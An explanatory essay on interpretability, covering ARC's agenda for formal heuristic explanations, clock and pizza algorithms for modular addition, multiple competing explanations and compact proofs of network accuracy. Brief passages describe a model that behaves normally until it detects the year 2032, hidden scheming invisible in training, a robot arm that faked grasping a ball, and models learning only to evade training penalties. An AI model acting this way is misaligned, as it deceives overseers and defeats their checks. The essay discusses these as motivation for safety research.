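# Can a scientist's informal understanding of a neural network be made precise enough to scale?

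## The question and the terms it needs

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers set by a training procedure rather than a programmer. A person can read every number and still have no idea why the program works. Interpretability is the study of how a network's internal workings produce its outputs. It has been most successful with small networks, where a researcher can often say, after some study, "this network works because it does X."

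That sentence expresses an informal understanding, meaning a person's grasp of why something happens, stated in words and checked by judgement. What would a machine need to produce the equivalent sentence for any network, and what would anyone else need to check it?

### A network of ten numbers

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit responsible for much of the formal work on this question, released a collection of tiny networks called *AlgZoo* as test cases. One of them is a good first example. It reads two numbers, one after the other, and must report the position of the second-largest, which is the smaller of the two. It has ten parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. ARC also built a version by hand in which all ten are +1 or −1, which makes it simple enough to follow on paper.

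The network holds two intermediate values, *a* and *b*, which both start at 0. When a number *x* arrives, the network replaces *a* with *b* − *a* + *x* and *b* with *a* − *b* − *x*, using the old values of both, and then turns any negative result into 0, an operation called a ReLU. Suppose the inputs are 3 and then 5. After the 3, *a* is 3 and *b* is 0. After the 5, *a* is 2, and *b* would be −2 and so becomes 0. The network then gives the first position a score of *a* − *b* and the second a score of *b* − *a*, here 2 and −2. It picks the position with the higher score, which is the first, where the 3 was. Algebra shows that the first score always equals the second input minus the first, so a researcher can say that the network works because it subtracts one input from the other.

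This example illustrates most of the vocabulary. Intermediate values such as *a* and *b* are activations. A layer is a step that turns one set of activations into the next, and large networks have many layers. Training starts from random parameters and computes the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the outputs are on a set of examples. It then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process many times. A behaviour here is a measurable fact about a network's outputs over a stated set of inputs, such as its accuracy on them.

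Three network designs are common in this field. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) passes its whole input through a fixed stack of layers. A recurrent network (RNN) reads a sequence one item at a time and reuses the same layer at each step, as the ten-number network does. A transformer, the design behind today's large language models, processes all the items in a sequence together and calculates in each layer how much information to move from one position to another.

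Training rarely produces parameters as tidy as +1 and −1. The trained version of the ten-parameter network makes a mistake on roughly one input pair in 13,000, and a reader can't infer that error rate from the description "it subtracts".

### What "precise enough" demands

An explanation must meet three requirements to be precise enough to carry over to other networks, and it can easily meet one but fail the other two.

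First, people must be able to check an explanation without relying on anyone's judgement. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) makes this possible by requiring a number. In *AlgZoo*, ARC treats an explanation of a trained model as a mechanistic estimate of its loss or accuracy, meaning one deduced from the network's structure without assuming that unseen cases resemble seen ones. Anyone can then compare the estimate with the measured value. For the trained ten-parameter network, the deduction gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to what ARC measured.

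Other researchers take a different approach to rigour. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) argues that networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract and understand, and that the fit between an explanation and a model is well defined and can be assessed. This kind of account keeps the causal story central, whereas ARC is willing to give it up if the numerical result is accurate.

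A single procedure must also be able to find the explanation for any network. Somebody found the subtraction above by studying ten numbers, and that skill does not automatically carry over to other networks. ARC's researchers tried a larger network of the same family, with 432 parameters and ten inputs instead of two. They worked out what several of its neurons compute (a neuron is the unit that holds one activation), but could not use this to estimate the network's accuracy adequately.

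The compute needed to explain a network should also grow no faster than the compute needed to train it. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* states this requirement precisely: for every training algorithm, there should be an explaining algorithm whose running time is at most a fixed multiple of the training time. The explaining algorithm would run alongside training and build its explanation as the parameters change. If explaining a network took as much compute as training it, the total would double, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe. This requirement is still hard to meet. ARC's analysis of the ten-parameter network divides the possible inputs into regions and checks them more or less one by one, but the number of regions grows exponentially with the network's depth, so a method that works perfectly on ten parameters can be useless on a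 deep network.

Together, these demands leave little role for a human reader. The Alignment Research Center expects that an explanation of a real network could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person. It would be written in a formal language, and an algorithm would read it and calculate the estimate. ARC contrasts this "full, algorithmic understanding" with the partial, human understanding that nearly everyone else in the field seeks. *AlgZoo* concedes that ARC's approach is ambitious and mechanistic "but perhaps not" interpretability. That seems fair, because a person who has such an explanation can predict what the network does but may be no better able to say why.

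### From ten parameters to trillions

The networks in *AlgZoo* have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The largest one that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) believes it more or less fully understands has 32. Large language models are much larger. In *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026), ARC's founder Paul Christiano writes of explaining "a model with trillions of parameters", which is at least thirty billion times as many as 32.

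His example is GPT-5.6, a language model from OpenAI. Anyone can measure how often it solves randomly generated mathematics problems, but there is no known way to predict that rate by analysing how the model works. He observes that in mathematics and physics, analysis has nearly always eventually explained the surprising results of clean computational experiments. There seems to be no hope of such explanations for neural networks any time soon.

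It is not obvious that researchers need to understand a network with 432 parameters before they can understand one with trillions. Much of the field prefers to understand very large models partially, and ARC thinks it has neglected fully understanding slightly complex ones. ARC argues that large language models can easily perform the tasks in *AlgZoo*, so a method that claims to explain a large language model fully should first be able to explain the tiny networks. This argument is persuasive against anyone who promises full understanding, but less so against researchers who only want to know enough about a large model to catch a particular fault.

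### Sampling, proof and heuristic explanation

The standard statement of the difficulty comes from a talk Christiano gave at the Simons Institute in Berkeley in August 2023, *Formalizing Explanations of Neural Network Behaviors*. Christiano (2023) said that research on the mechanisms inside networks usually aims at an informal human understanding of how a model works, which makes the results hard to evaluate and raises doubts about whether the approach can scale. Formal proofs about networks, meanwhile, "seem far out of reach both in theory and practice". He proposed a notion of explanation much weaker than proof that might still bring similar safety benefits. He presented a research direction and theoretical questions, but no results yet.

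The obvious way to learn about a network's behaviour is sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and averaging the outputs. Sampling requires no explanation of how the network works, and it can be used on a network of any size. Its accuracy is also predictable. The expected squared error is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so one more decimal place takes a hundred times as many runs. But sampling assumes that untested inputs resemble the tested ones. It can also show that there must be some reason for a network's high accuracy without revealing anything about that reason.

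A proof involves no such bet, because it covers every input. The simplest proof checks each input in turn, which is infeasible even for a network with 100 yes-or-no inputs, since these have about 10³⁰ combinations. Researchers have found shorter proofs, called compact proofs, for a small transformer, but ARC does not expect the approach to scale to large networks. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (Hilton, 2024) explains why. A proof has to account for every way the parts of a network might interact, including interactions irrelevant to the behaviour in question. Each interaction adds an error term, and the proof must assume the worst about each term, so the guarantee becomes looser as the terms accumulate. It is also notoriously hard to prove that something lacks structure. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the decimal digits of π are zeros.

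Everyone would still guess 1/10, and a heuristic explanation can justify that kind of guess. It is a formal argument that assumes only the structure someone has pointed out, and it can be revised when more is found. Because no pattern is known in the digits of π, the argument treats them as random and gives each possible digit a probability of 1/10. If a mathematician discovered a pattern, the estimate would change. The argument relies on the presumption of independence, which treats two quantities as unrelated until there is a reason to relate them.

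Hilton points out that interpretability researchers already reason this way. In one image-recognition network, a neuron that responds to curves feeds into a later neuron that also responds to curves, and researchers use the earlier neuron to explain the later one. To be rigorous, they would have to rule out a third neuron that cancels the signal, but they presume there is none because nobody has pointed one out.

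A heuristic explanation can be wrong. Confidence in it depends on having searched thoroughly for structure, and "thoroughly" has not yet been defined. ARC accepts this risk in the hope of gaining accuracy. Its central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that estimates deduced from structure can be at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation.

### Failures too rare to test for

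Sampling is dependable, but the Alignment Research Center wants to compete with it because the failures it worries about most may never turn up in a test. The center's stated mission is to align future machine learning systems with human interests. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) described a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Such a failure can be extremely rare among the inputs that testers try but become common once the model's circumstances change.

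The Alignment Research Center illustrates how knowing a network's structure could reduce the number of runs needed to estimate a rare risk. Imagine a detector that flags an output as catastrophic only when three independent conditions hold together, each of which holds once in a million times. The chance of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸, and finding this by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Estimating each condition's probability separately and multiplying the results would take only about three million. This method relies on the conditions being independent, so an explanation used to justify that assumption needs to be very good. If the three conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

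*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one staff member's view of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes how ARC plans to use such estimates. Software would monitor a model's training and detect structure as it forms. It would pass a formal description of that structure, called advice, to an algorithm that estimates the probability of catastrophic behaviour. Further training would then lower that estimate. According to the essay, much of this is still missing, and ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem in turning structure into advice.

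A related hope is to detect when a model gets good results for bad reasons. Neyman, in *Heuristic Arguments*, gives the example of a robot arm that OpenAI researchers trained to grasp a ball. The arm learned to place itself in front of the camera so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. Given an explanation of why a model does well on trusted examples, one could check whether the same explanation covers its success on a new input, and raise an alarm if it does not. *A Mike's-Eye View* reports that nobody has yet turned this idea into a well-defined conjecture and that ARC has mostly set it aside for now.

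A deeper doubt is whether a search would find the explanations that matter. An explanation has limited room, and *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* notes that a model's hidden scheming may contribute nothing to its performance in training. The search would still have to use some of that room for the scheming, but none for the countless other things that contribute nothing. The writer could not see how to arrange that. In a later reply, someone back at ARC claims much clearer answers in 2026 than in 2025, though perhaps not more comforting ones.

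Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, planning to focus mainly on its research agenda for the following six months. He previously led the language model alignment team at OpenAI and worked on AI safety for the US government. He estimates a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods of aligning and controlling AI will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. Developers can penalise bad behaviour in training, but a model may learn only to avoid the penalty. If existing methods do break down, other safety work would serve to give researchers time to develop a different approach, and he regards ARC's as the most promising single backup.

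It depends on two assumptions. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, which he thinks is less likely than not. This second assumption restates the requirement about effort. His main reason for optimism is the history of mathematics, in which people both found and explained the phenomena by hand. Nobody knows whether the pattern also holds for phenomena found by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of parameters in training.

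In September 2026, Christiano wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that there is a meaningful risk of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". That leaves little time for a long theoretical project. He guesses that ARC, his own organisation, has about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. He also thinks ARC's bet is specific enough that, if it is going to fail, there is a significant probability ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

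## Modular addition: what a scientist understands about a small network

Addition modulo a number is ordinary addition that starts again from zero when it reaches that number. On a twelve-hour clock, six hours after 8 o'clock is 2 o'clock, which mathematicians write as 8 + 6 = 2 (mod 12). A small network can learn this operation from examples, and the explanation of how one network did so is probably the best known in interpretability.

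In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a single-layer transformer to add modulo 113. The network received two numbers between 0 and 112 and gave a score, called a logit, to each of the 113 possible answers. There are only 12,769 possible input pairs. The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of them and tested it on the rest.

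The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on pairs it hadn't seen, as one would expect if it had memorised the training pairs. After around 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking, and Nanda and his colleagues wanted to know what had changed inside the network.

### The clock

Their answer was that the network turns numbers into angles. The numbers from 0 to 112 can be pictured as evenly spaced points on a circle. Adding *a* and *b* then means turning through the angle of *a* and then the angle of *b*. A total above 112 completes a full turn, so the count starts again from zero without a separate step.

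The network represents each point on the circle by its coordinates, which are a cosine and a sine. If *w* is the angle between one number and the next, then *a* becomes cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), and *b* becomes cos(*wb*) and sin(*wb*). Two identities from school trigonometry then give the coordinates of the sum:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

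The attention and MLP layers carry out these multiplications. The last step gives each candidate answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns, and among the 113 candidates this happens only for the correct one.

A single circle separates candidate answers poorly because neighbours get almost the same score. With the numbers in their usual order, the right answer scores 1 and the next number scores 0.998. The trained network uses five circles, on which consecutive numbers sit 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 places apart. A wrong answer that is close to the right one on one circle is usually far away on another. If all five circles counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the next number about −2.

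The researchers called this procedure Fourier multiplication. It later became known as the clock algorithm.

### The evidence for the clock

A Fourier transform rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves and shows how strong each frequency is. Nanda and colleagues applied one to the network's embedding, the table that turns each input number into activations. They found only six frequencies with non-negligible strength, and the later layers made significant use of five of them. Memorised answers should be spread over many frequencies, so finding so few was a strong hint that the network had not just memorised them.

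They then looked for the trigonometry itself. Of the 512 neurons in the MLP layer, 433 closely followed a simple formula using sines and cosines of a single frequency. The logits were a better test. There are about 1.4 million of them, one for every combination of two inputs and a candidate answer, and a weighted sum of five cosines accounted for 95 per cent of their variation.

A good fit can still be a coincidence, so the researchers also tried ablation, which means removing part of a network and measuring what changes. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits made the loss much worse, while removing everything except those five lowered it by 70 per cent. It is hard to see why removing almost everything the explanation leaves out would improve the network, unless the explanation had identified the part that computes the answer.

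The explanation also helped the researchers detect changes during training that accuracy did not reveal. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change steadily while the network's visible performance stays flat. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies are kept, so it measures how well the clock works by itself. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when those frequencies are removed, so it measures how much the network still relies on memorization.

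For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised. From then until about pass 9,400, restricted loss fell and excluded loss rose, although performance on unseen pairs hardly changed. The clock was forming while the memorised answers were still in place. Accuracy jumped only afterwards, as weight decay, a training rule that shrinks parameters, removed the memorised answers. Grokking had looked sudden because the ordinary measurements could not detect the first part of the process.

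The researchers say in the abstract that they "fully reverse engineer" the algorithm. That slightly overstates the result, because 79 neurons did not fit the formula well and 5 per cent of the variation in the logits remained unexplained. They acknowledge that the analysis took a great deal of manual effort, that the progress measures apply only to small networks on this task, and that the theory does not predict when the jump will occur.

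### The pizza

Later in 2023, Zhong, Liu and colleagues reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* that some networks also arrange the numbers in circles but do not add them in this way. The clock has to multiply a quantity that depends on *a* by one that depends on *b*, and attention makes that possible. The team trained a transformer to add modulo 59 with its attention fixed at a constant value, which left it mainly with additions and ReLUs, and it still learned the task perfectly.

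This network averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On a twelve-hour clock, 0 and 2 add up to 2, as do 11 and 3, and 8 and 6. The midpoints of the first two pairs lie in the direction of 1, and the midpoint of the third lies in the direction of 7, directly opposite. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on the line through 1 and 7. Each of the other sums has its own line, and together the lines divide the circle into slices like a pizza.

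To find the answer, the network only has to determine which pair of opposite slices contains the midpoint. It doesn't matter which of the two slices it is, so the calculation needs an absolute value, which ReLUs can easily compute, rather than multiplication.

With only one circle, the pizza, unlike the clock, cannot add two numbers that sit directly opposite each other, because their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which lies on every line. On the twelve-hour clock, for example, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have different answers but the same midpoint. The pizza's score for a candidate answer is the clock's score multiplied by |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)|, which shrinks towards zero as the inputs approach opposite sides. Using several circles helps, since a pair that is opposite on one circle is usually not opposite on another. Zhong and colleagues found that their network was right 32.8 per cent of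 the time with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three.

A network's score for the right answer should therefore depend on how far apart the inputs are if it uses the pizza algorithm, but not if it uses the clock. The constant-attention network showed this dependence clearly, and a standard transformer did not. When the researchers isolated single circles in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained over 99 per cent of the variation in its logits.

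The clock formula explained about 75 per cent of the same variation, even though the network does not use the clock. A researcher who had considered only the clock would have found that its formula mostly fit.

Zhong and his colleagues then trained many networks with attention set at different strengths between constant and normal. As the strength rose, the networks switched sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. Some networks probably use a mixture, and most do not fit either description neatly. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy passed a strict test for arranging the numbers in circles, and the share was 6 to 12 per cent for networks with two to four layers. Some of the others laid the numbers out along a line or a looping curve in three dimensions. The researchers left those for future study.

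### One algorithm or several

Modular addition is a simple example of what mathematicians call a group, a collection of operations that can be done one after another and always undone. The ways of shuffling five cards form another. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) asked in *A Toy Model of Universality* whether networks trained on different groups learn the same kind of algorithm.

Group representations are a natural generalisation of the clock. A representation replaces each operation in a group with a matrix, a grid of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to doing one operation after the other. For turns of a circle, the matrices contain the same sines and cosines that the clock uses. Chughtai and his co-authors proposed that networks learn such matrices, multiply them and read the answer from the product.

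Stander, Yu and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023). They studied networks trained to combine shuffles of five and six items. By their account, the neurons sort shuffles into families, such as all those moving a particular card to a particular place, and the network identifies the combined shuffle from the families that shuffle belongs to. Two teams had analyzed very similar networks and checked their work, but they described different algorithms. Researchers have since tested explanations of this kind more strictly by turning them into proofs.

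*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clocks and pizzas are both versions of one procedure, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The classical theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5 is 8. Because 59 is prime, it cannot be split exactly in this way, but a network can do something similar.

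In one pizza network, for instance, some neurons follow a wave that repeats every 3.93 numbers. If one of these neurons responds strongly to a number, it also responds strongly to the numbers four above and four below. The neurons at one frequency narrow the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and the sets from a few different frequencies have only one member in common. The same pattern appears in clock networks.

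The earlier finding still holds, because pizza networks are less confident about opposite inputs. Whether there are two algorithms or one depends on how detailed the description is.

A similar reversal happened with multiplication. Earlier analyses of networks that multiply modulo a prime had found waves at every frequency, which suggested an algorithm much less interpretable than the clock. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that researchers had been using the wrong transform. Modulo 7, every number except 0 is a power of 3, so multiplying these numbers amounts to adding exponents. For example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5, the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. With a transform suited to exponents, the multiplication networks look as tidy as the addition networks, and they run a clock.

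*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometry in a very different kind of network, a diffusion model, which generates images. The model was trained on pictures that stand for numbers.

### What the researcher had

When the clock explanation felt complete, the researcher had something that a printout of the parameters would not have given him. Philosophers of science have several accounts of understanding that might explain what it was, and modular addition is simple enough to test them on.

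Henk de Regt connects understanding with a skill. On his account, scientists find a theory intelligible when they can recognise its characteristic consequences without calculating exactly. Anyone who has followed the pizza algorithm has this skill to some degree. They can tell at once that the algorithm will do badly on pairs of inputs from opposite sides of the circle, and that a second circle will help.

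The skill has gaps even among experts. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in their clock network, the scores did not depend on the distance between the inputs, as they expected, but unexpectedly varied with the sum of the inputs. They guessed that an imperfect final step was the cause. A skill of this kind also belongs to a person, so if an explanation is as large as the network and only a machine can read it, nobody understands the network in de Regt's sense.

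Daniel Wilkenfeld connects understanding with compression. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi present his view, people understand a set of observations if they have a shorter description from which they could reproduce the observations or predict new ones. The clock does well by this standard, because five frequencies and their weights account for most of the variation in 1.4 million logits.

But "it adds modulo 113" is even shorter and reproduces every correct answer, without explaining how the network works. An explanation has to compress the network's internal activity, and the compression account leaves open how much of that activity matters. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that a zip file is also compressed but does not obviously give anyone more understanding than the original file. They conclude that explanations are the compressions that help people understand, which is plausible but leaves "understand"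 undefined. The Alignment Research Center's attempt to measure understanding in bits can be seen as a way to avoid relying on a human reader.

James Woodward holds that an explanation should tell us what would have been different if something had changed. Of these accounts, his is the closest to what interpretability researchers do. The clock description predicts which frequencies the network can lose without harm, and ablation results matched those predictions. The pizza description implies that a network reduced to one circle should fail for pairs of inputs a certain distance apart, and accuracy did drop to zero at particular distances. A researcher who had only found an appealing pattern would have been unlikely to make these successful predictions.

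Ayonrinde and Jaburi build on this causal tradition in their account of interpretability. They consider an explanation valid if it concerns the network itself and not the software around it, refers to things that are really there, gives a continuous chain of causes, and can be refuted. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer. As an explanation of a clock network, the pizza algorithm would be behaviourally faithful, since both can add perfectly, but it would not be explanatorily faithful, because its intermediate steps are different.

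Even a poor explanation can be valid. A full trace of the computation, listing every multiplication the network performs for every input, would satisfy the four conditions, and its steps would match the network's exactly. But they consider the trace a poor explanation because it compresses nothing. They note that researchers already have complete knowledge of networks at this level and remain baffled by them.

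In their view, which of two valid explanations is better depends partly on the person receiving it. Someone who wants to make a crude change to a network needs a less precise explanation than someone who has to guarantee that the network is safe. The concepts a person starts with also matter. For example, a different transform made the multiplication networks comprehensible, though the networks themselves had not changed.

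However, if the quality of an explanation depends on the reader, it is hard to automate the search for explanations. The clock explanation, as Nanda and colleagues left it, also does not provide the mechanistic estimate that the Alignment Research Center asks for. It gives a good reason to expect right answers, but the researchers found the network's loss by running it.

### Tens of thousands of explanations for one network

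All this assumes there is a single explanation to find. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough for them to list and check the candidate explanations.

Their first example was a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. Engineers can build XOR from simpler logic gates in many ways, for example as "at least one, but not both". They asked which gates this network had learned and which neurons computed them.

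One common method starts by finding a circuit, a part of the network that can do the job without the rest. The researchers tried every possible circuit and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They labelled the neurons in each circuit with logic gates that were consistent with the neurons' activations. On average, a circuit allowed 536 labellings, for a total of about 45,500 explanations.

Another method starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that hold its intermediate values. To test a match, a researcher runs the network on one input, replaces some activations with those from a run on a different input, and checks whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. This test, called an interchange intervention, applies Woodward's idea quite strictly. The researchers tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

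The problem grew with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations from the circuit method rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one explanation.

This may not extend to modular addition. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from noise the researchers added, so there is little evidence to rule out explanations. Addition modulo 113 has 12,769 inputs, and an explanation has to fit all of them. The researchers found some support for this reasoning, since networks trained to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates. But when they trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

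Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined the interchange test. The test requires an alignment map, a function that translates the network's activations into the variables of the proposed algorithm. Nearly everyone uses linear maps, which only take weighted sums, but the theory behind the test, called causal abstraction, does not require this. The researchers proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task passes the test on any network that performs the task. The proof needs some technical assumptions, most importantly that no layer loses information about the input.

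They also tried it in practice on language models from the Pythia family. In the task, one named person gives something to another, and the model must name the recipient. With a flexible enough map, the proposed algorithm matched perfectly even in models whose parameters were still random and which could not do the task at all, so the match evidently came from the map rather than from anything the models had learned.

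Some results suggested how to tell the difference. A flexible map failed when tested on names that were not in its training data. Linear maps scored close to perfect only on the trained model, and their scores roughly tracked the model's progress at the task. Sutter and colleagues say this makes them inclined to trust linear maps, but they cannot formally justify the intuition.

### Replies

The most direct reply is to allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), which defends the approach, says that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. But small networks do have such variables, so the restriction could make a researcher miss the real mechanism. *Parasite Features* (2026) also shows that even some linear maps find spurious pathways. In one of its tests, the gender of a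 sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

Scientists usually choose between competing explanations by preferring the simplest, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi have developed criteria of this sort for interpretability. Méloux and his co-authors doubt that this is enough, since it seems arbitrary to reject an entirely different explanation just because it uses one more neuron. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes a neater objection by describing a model with two equally small explanations that are mirror images of each other. Any preference that treats the two sides alike cannot choose between these explanations.

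Most of the competing explanations may also be different versions of the same explanation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found different circuits for the same task in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, and reports that the circuits were interchangeable in function. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) used its own functional measurement and found that its circuits were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) suggests that the answer may vary from case to case. It tested groups of neurons in three families of language models and found that alternatives were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. The problem is clearly not confined to toy networks, but its extent in large ones is unsettled.

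The deeper disagreement is about whether a network should have only one explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that each network has a unique ideal explanation, made of its own internal structure, which researchers try to approximate. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) challenges the assumption that a network has one true decomposition. It recommends pluralism, the view that different purposes call for different explanations and that no level of description is more real than the others.

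Pluralism works well for the clock and pizza algorithms, because a researcher can use both the 2025 unifying account, which describes what they have in common, and the 2023 accounts, which describe how they differ. Pluralism helps less with the XOR network, because Méloux and his colleagues kept the purpose and the level of detail fixed and still found explanations that contradict one another. The XOR network is also a problem for realists. There may well be a fact about which algorithm it runs, but researchers' tests cannot identify it.

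These tests also have trouble with partial explanations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that causal abstraction gives a yes-or-no result, so it is hard to use on an explanation that is only approximately right. Nearly every explanation of a trained network is approximate in this way, including the clock.

The remaining option is to judge explanations by what people can do with them. Méloux and his co-authors take this option seriously and compare it to classical mechanics, which has two formulations that assume different underlying entities but predict the same results, and nobody thinks physicists have to choose between them. The Alignment Research Center's standard is similar, in that two incompatible explanations both succeed if each leads to the correct error rate.

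## Finding the largest number: turning an explanation into a proof

Using an explanation to prove something is a demanding test of it. A researcher who understands why a network gives right answers should be able to guarantee its accuracy with less work than running it on every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using a network that picks out the largest number in a list.

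The network reads four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and has to output the largest. It is a transformer with one layer and no MLP, so nearly all the computation happens in a single attention head, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions. At the last position, the head gives every number a score, converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, and mixes the numbers' contributions in those proportions. The researchers trained 151 of these networks from different random starting points, each on less than 2.5 per cent of the possible lists. On average, the networks got 99.92 per cent of all lists right.

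### How the network does it

The informal account takes one sentence: the head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to.

Gross and colleagues worked this out on one network and then checked it on the others. Raising a number by 1 multiplied the attention it received by about 3.4. In the list 50, 10, 20, 48, for example, the 50 would get about twelve times as much attention as the 48, and the 10 and 20 almost none. The copying also worked, except for roughly the seven smallest numbers. About one random list in 7,000 consists entirely of those numbers.

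The account leaves out some parts of the network. Attention depends slightly on a number's position in the list, and the last number has a small direct influence on the output. When the researchers removed the effect of position on attention, average accuracy went from 99.92 to 99.93 per cent, so this effect seems safe to ignore. But a proof has to quantify the effect rather than rely on that judgement.

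### From the account to a guarantee

Each proof combines an argument with a calculation. The argument shows that the calculation never returns a figure above the true accuracy, whatever the network's parameters are, so the same argument works for every network of this design. Running the calculation on a particular network's parameters gives a guaranteed minimum, or lower bound, for that network's accuracy. Because the calculation is far longer than the argument, the researchers measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. They measured its tightness by how close the lower bound is to the true accuracy.

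Under these rules, a mistaken explanation can weaken the guarantee but cannot make it false. Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the calculation uses the worst effect the missing part could have, so a poor explanation, which leaves out a lot, gives a weak guarantee.

The longest proof uses no explanation. It consists of running the network on all 16.8 million lists and counting the right answers, which takes about 140 trillion operations and gives the exact accuracy. The shortest proof takes no work, but it shows only that every network is right at least 0 per cent of the time.

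The cubic proof lies between them and relies on the head's output being a weighted average. In the list 50, 10, 20, 48, the 10 and the 20 both pull the output away from 50, but a mixture of the two can't pull it further than the worse of them would in both positions. The proof therefore only has to check simplified lists such as 50, 10, 10, 48 and 50, 20, 20, 48, which contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other. If the network gets every simplified version of a list right, it must also get the original right. The proof also assumes the least favourable order for each list, which should make little difference because order hardly matters to these networks. The number of cases grows with the cube of the range of numbers instead of the fourth power.

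A proof must use the rest of the informal account to go below the cube. Small numbers get very little attention, so a proof can group all the numbers far enough below the largest and make a single worst-case assumption about them. The researchers built 100 proofs of this kind from different combinations of shortcuts, bringing the total to 102 strategies. The table gives average results for some of them.

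| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | none | 0% |
| Sub-cubic, bounding the attention matrices one at a time | about 2 million | 31.6% |
| Sub-cubic | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| Cubic | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Brute force | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |

The cubic proof is impressive because the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points below brute force's, and it takes about four million times fewer operations. This advantage grows with the length of the list. For networks that take 20 numbers as input, brute force would need about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as OpenAI used to train GPT-3, its 2020 language model. For the same networks, the cubic proof guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4 per cent in under two minutes.

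The two weaker sub-cubic proofs guarantee less than the cubic proof, even though they use more of the explanation. This may be because they are much shorter, and a short description of a network nearly always loses something. When Gross and colleagues compared proofs of similar length, they found that better understanding did help. Some of their short proofs treat the whole table of attention scores as one simple pattern, in which larger numbers score higher. The closer a network's table was to that pattern, the tighter its guarantee tended to be.

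They also counted the separate values each proof has to look up because the explanation doesn't supply them. Brute force needs about a billion, the cubic proof about 16,000, and the shortest proofs between 4,000 and 8,000. This supports the idea that short proofs require understanding, although they call the evidence preliminary. They also say they learned nothing qualitatively new about the network from the proofs.

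### Why the guarantees loosen

Suppose, for example, that the right answer leads its nearest rival by 2 points, and a hundred minor interactions inside the network each raise or lower that lead by 0.1. If the interactions are independent, most of them cancel out. Their total is typically around 1 point in either direction, and the right answer stays ahead about 97 per cent of the time. But unless someone shows why the interactions cancel, a proof has to allow for all hundred lowering the lead, by 10 points in total, so it can't guarantee that the right answer stays ahead.

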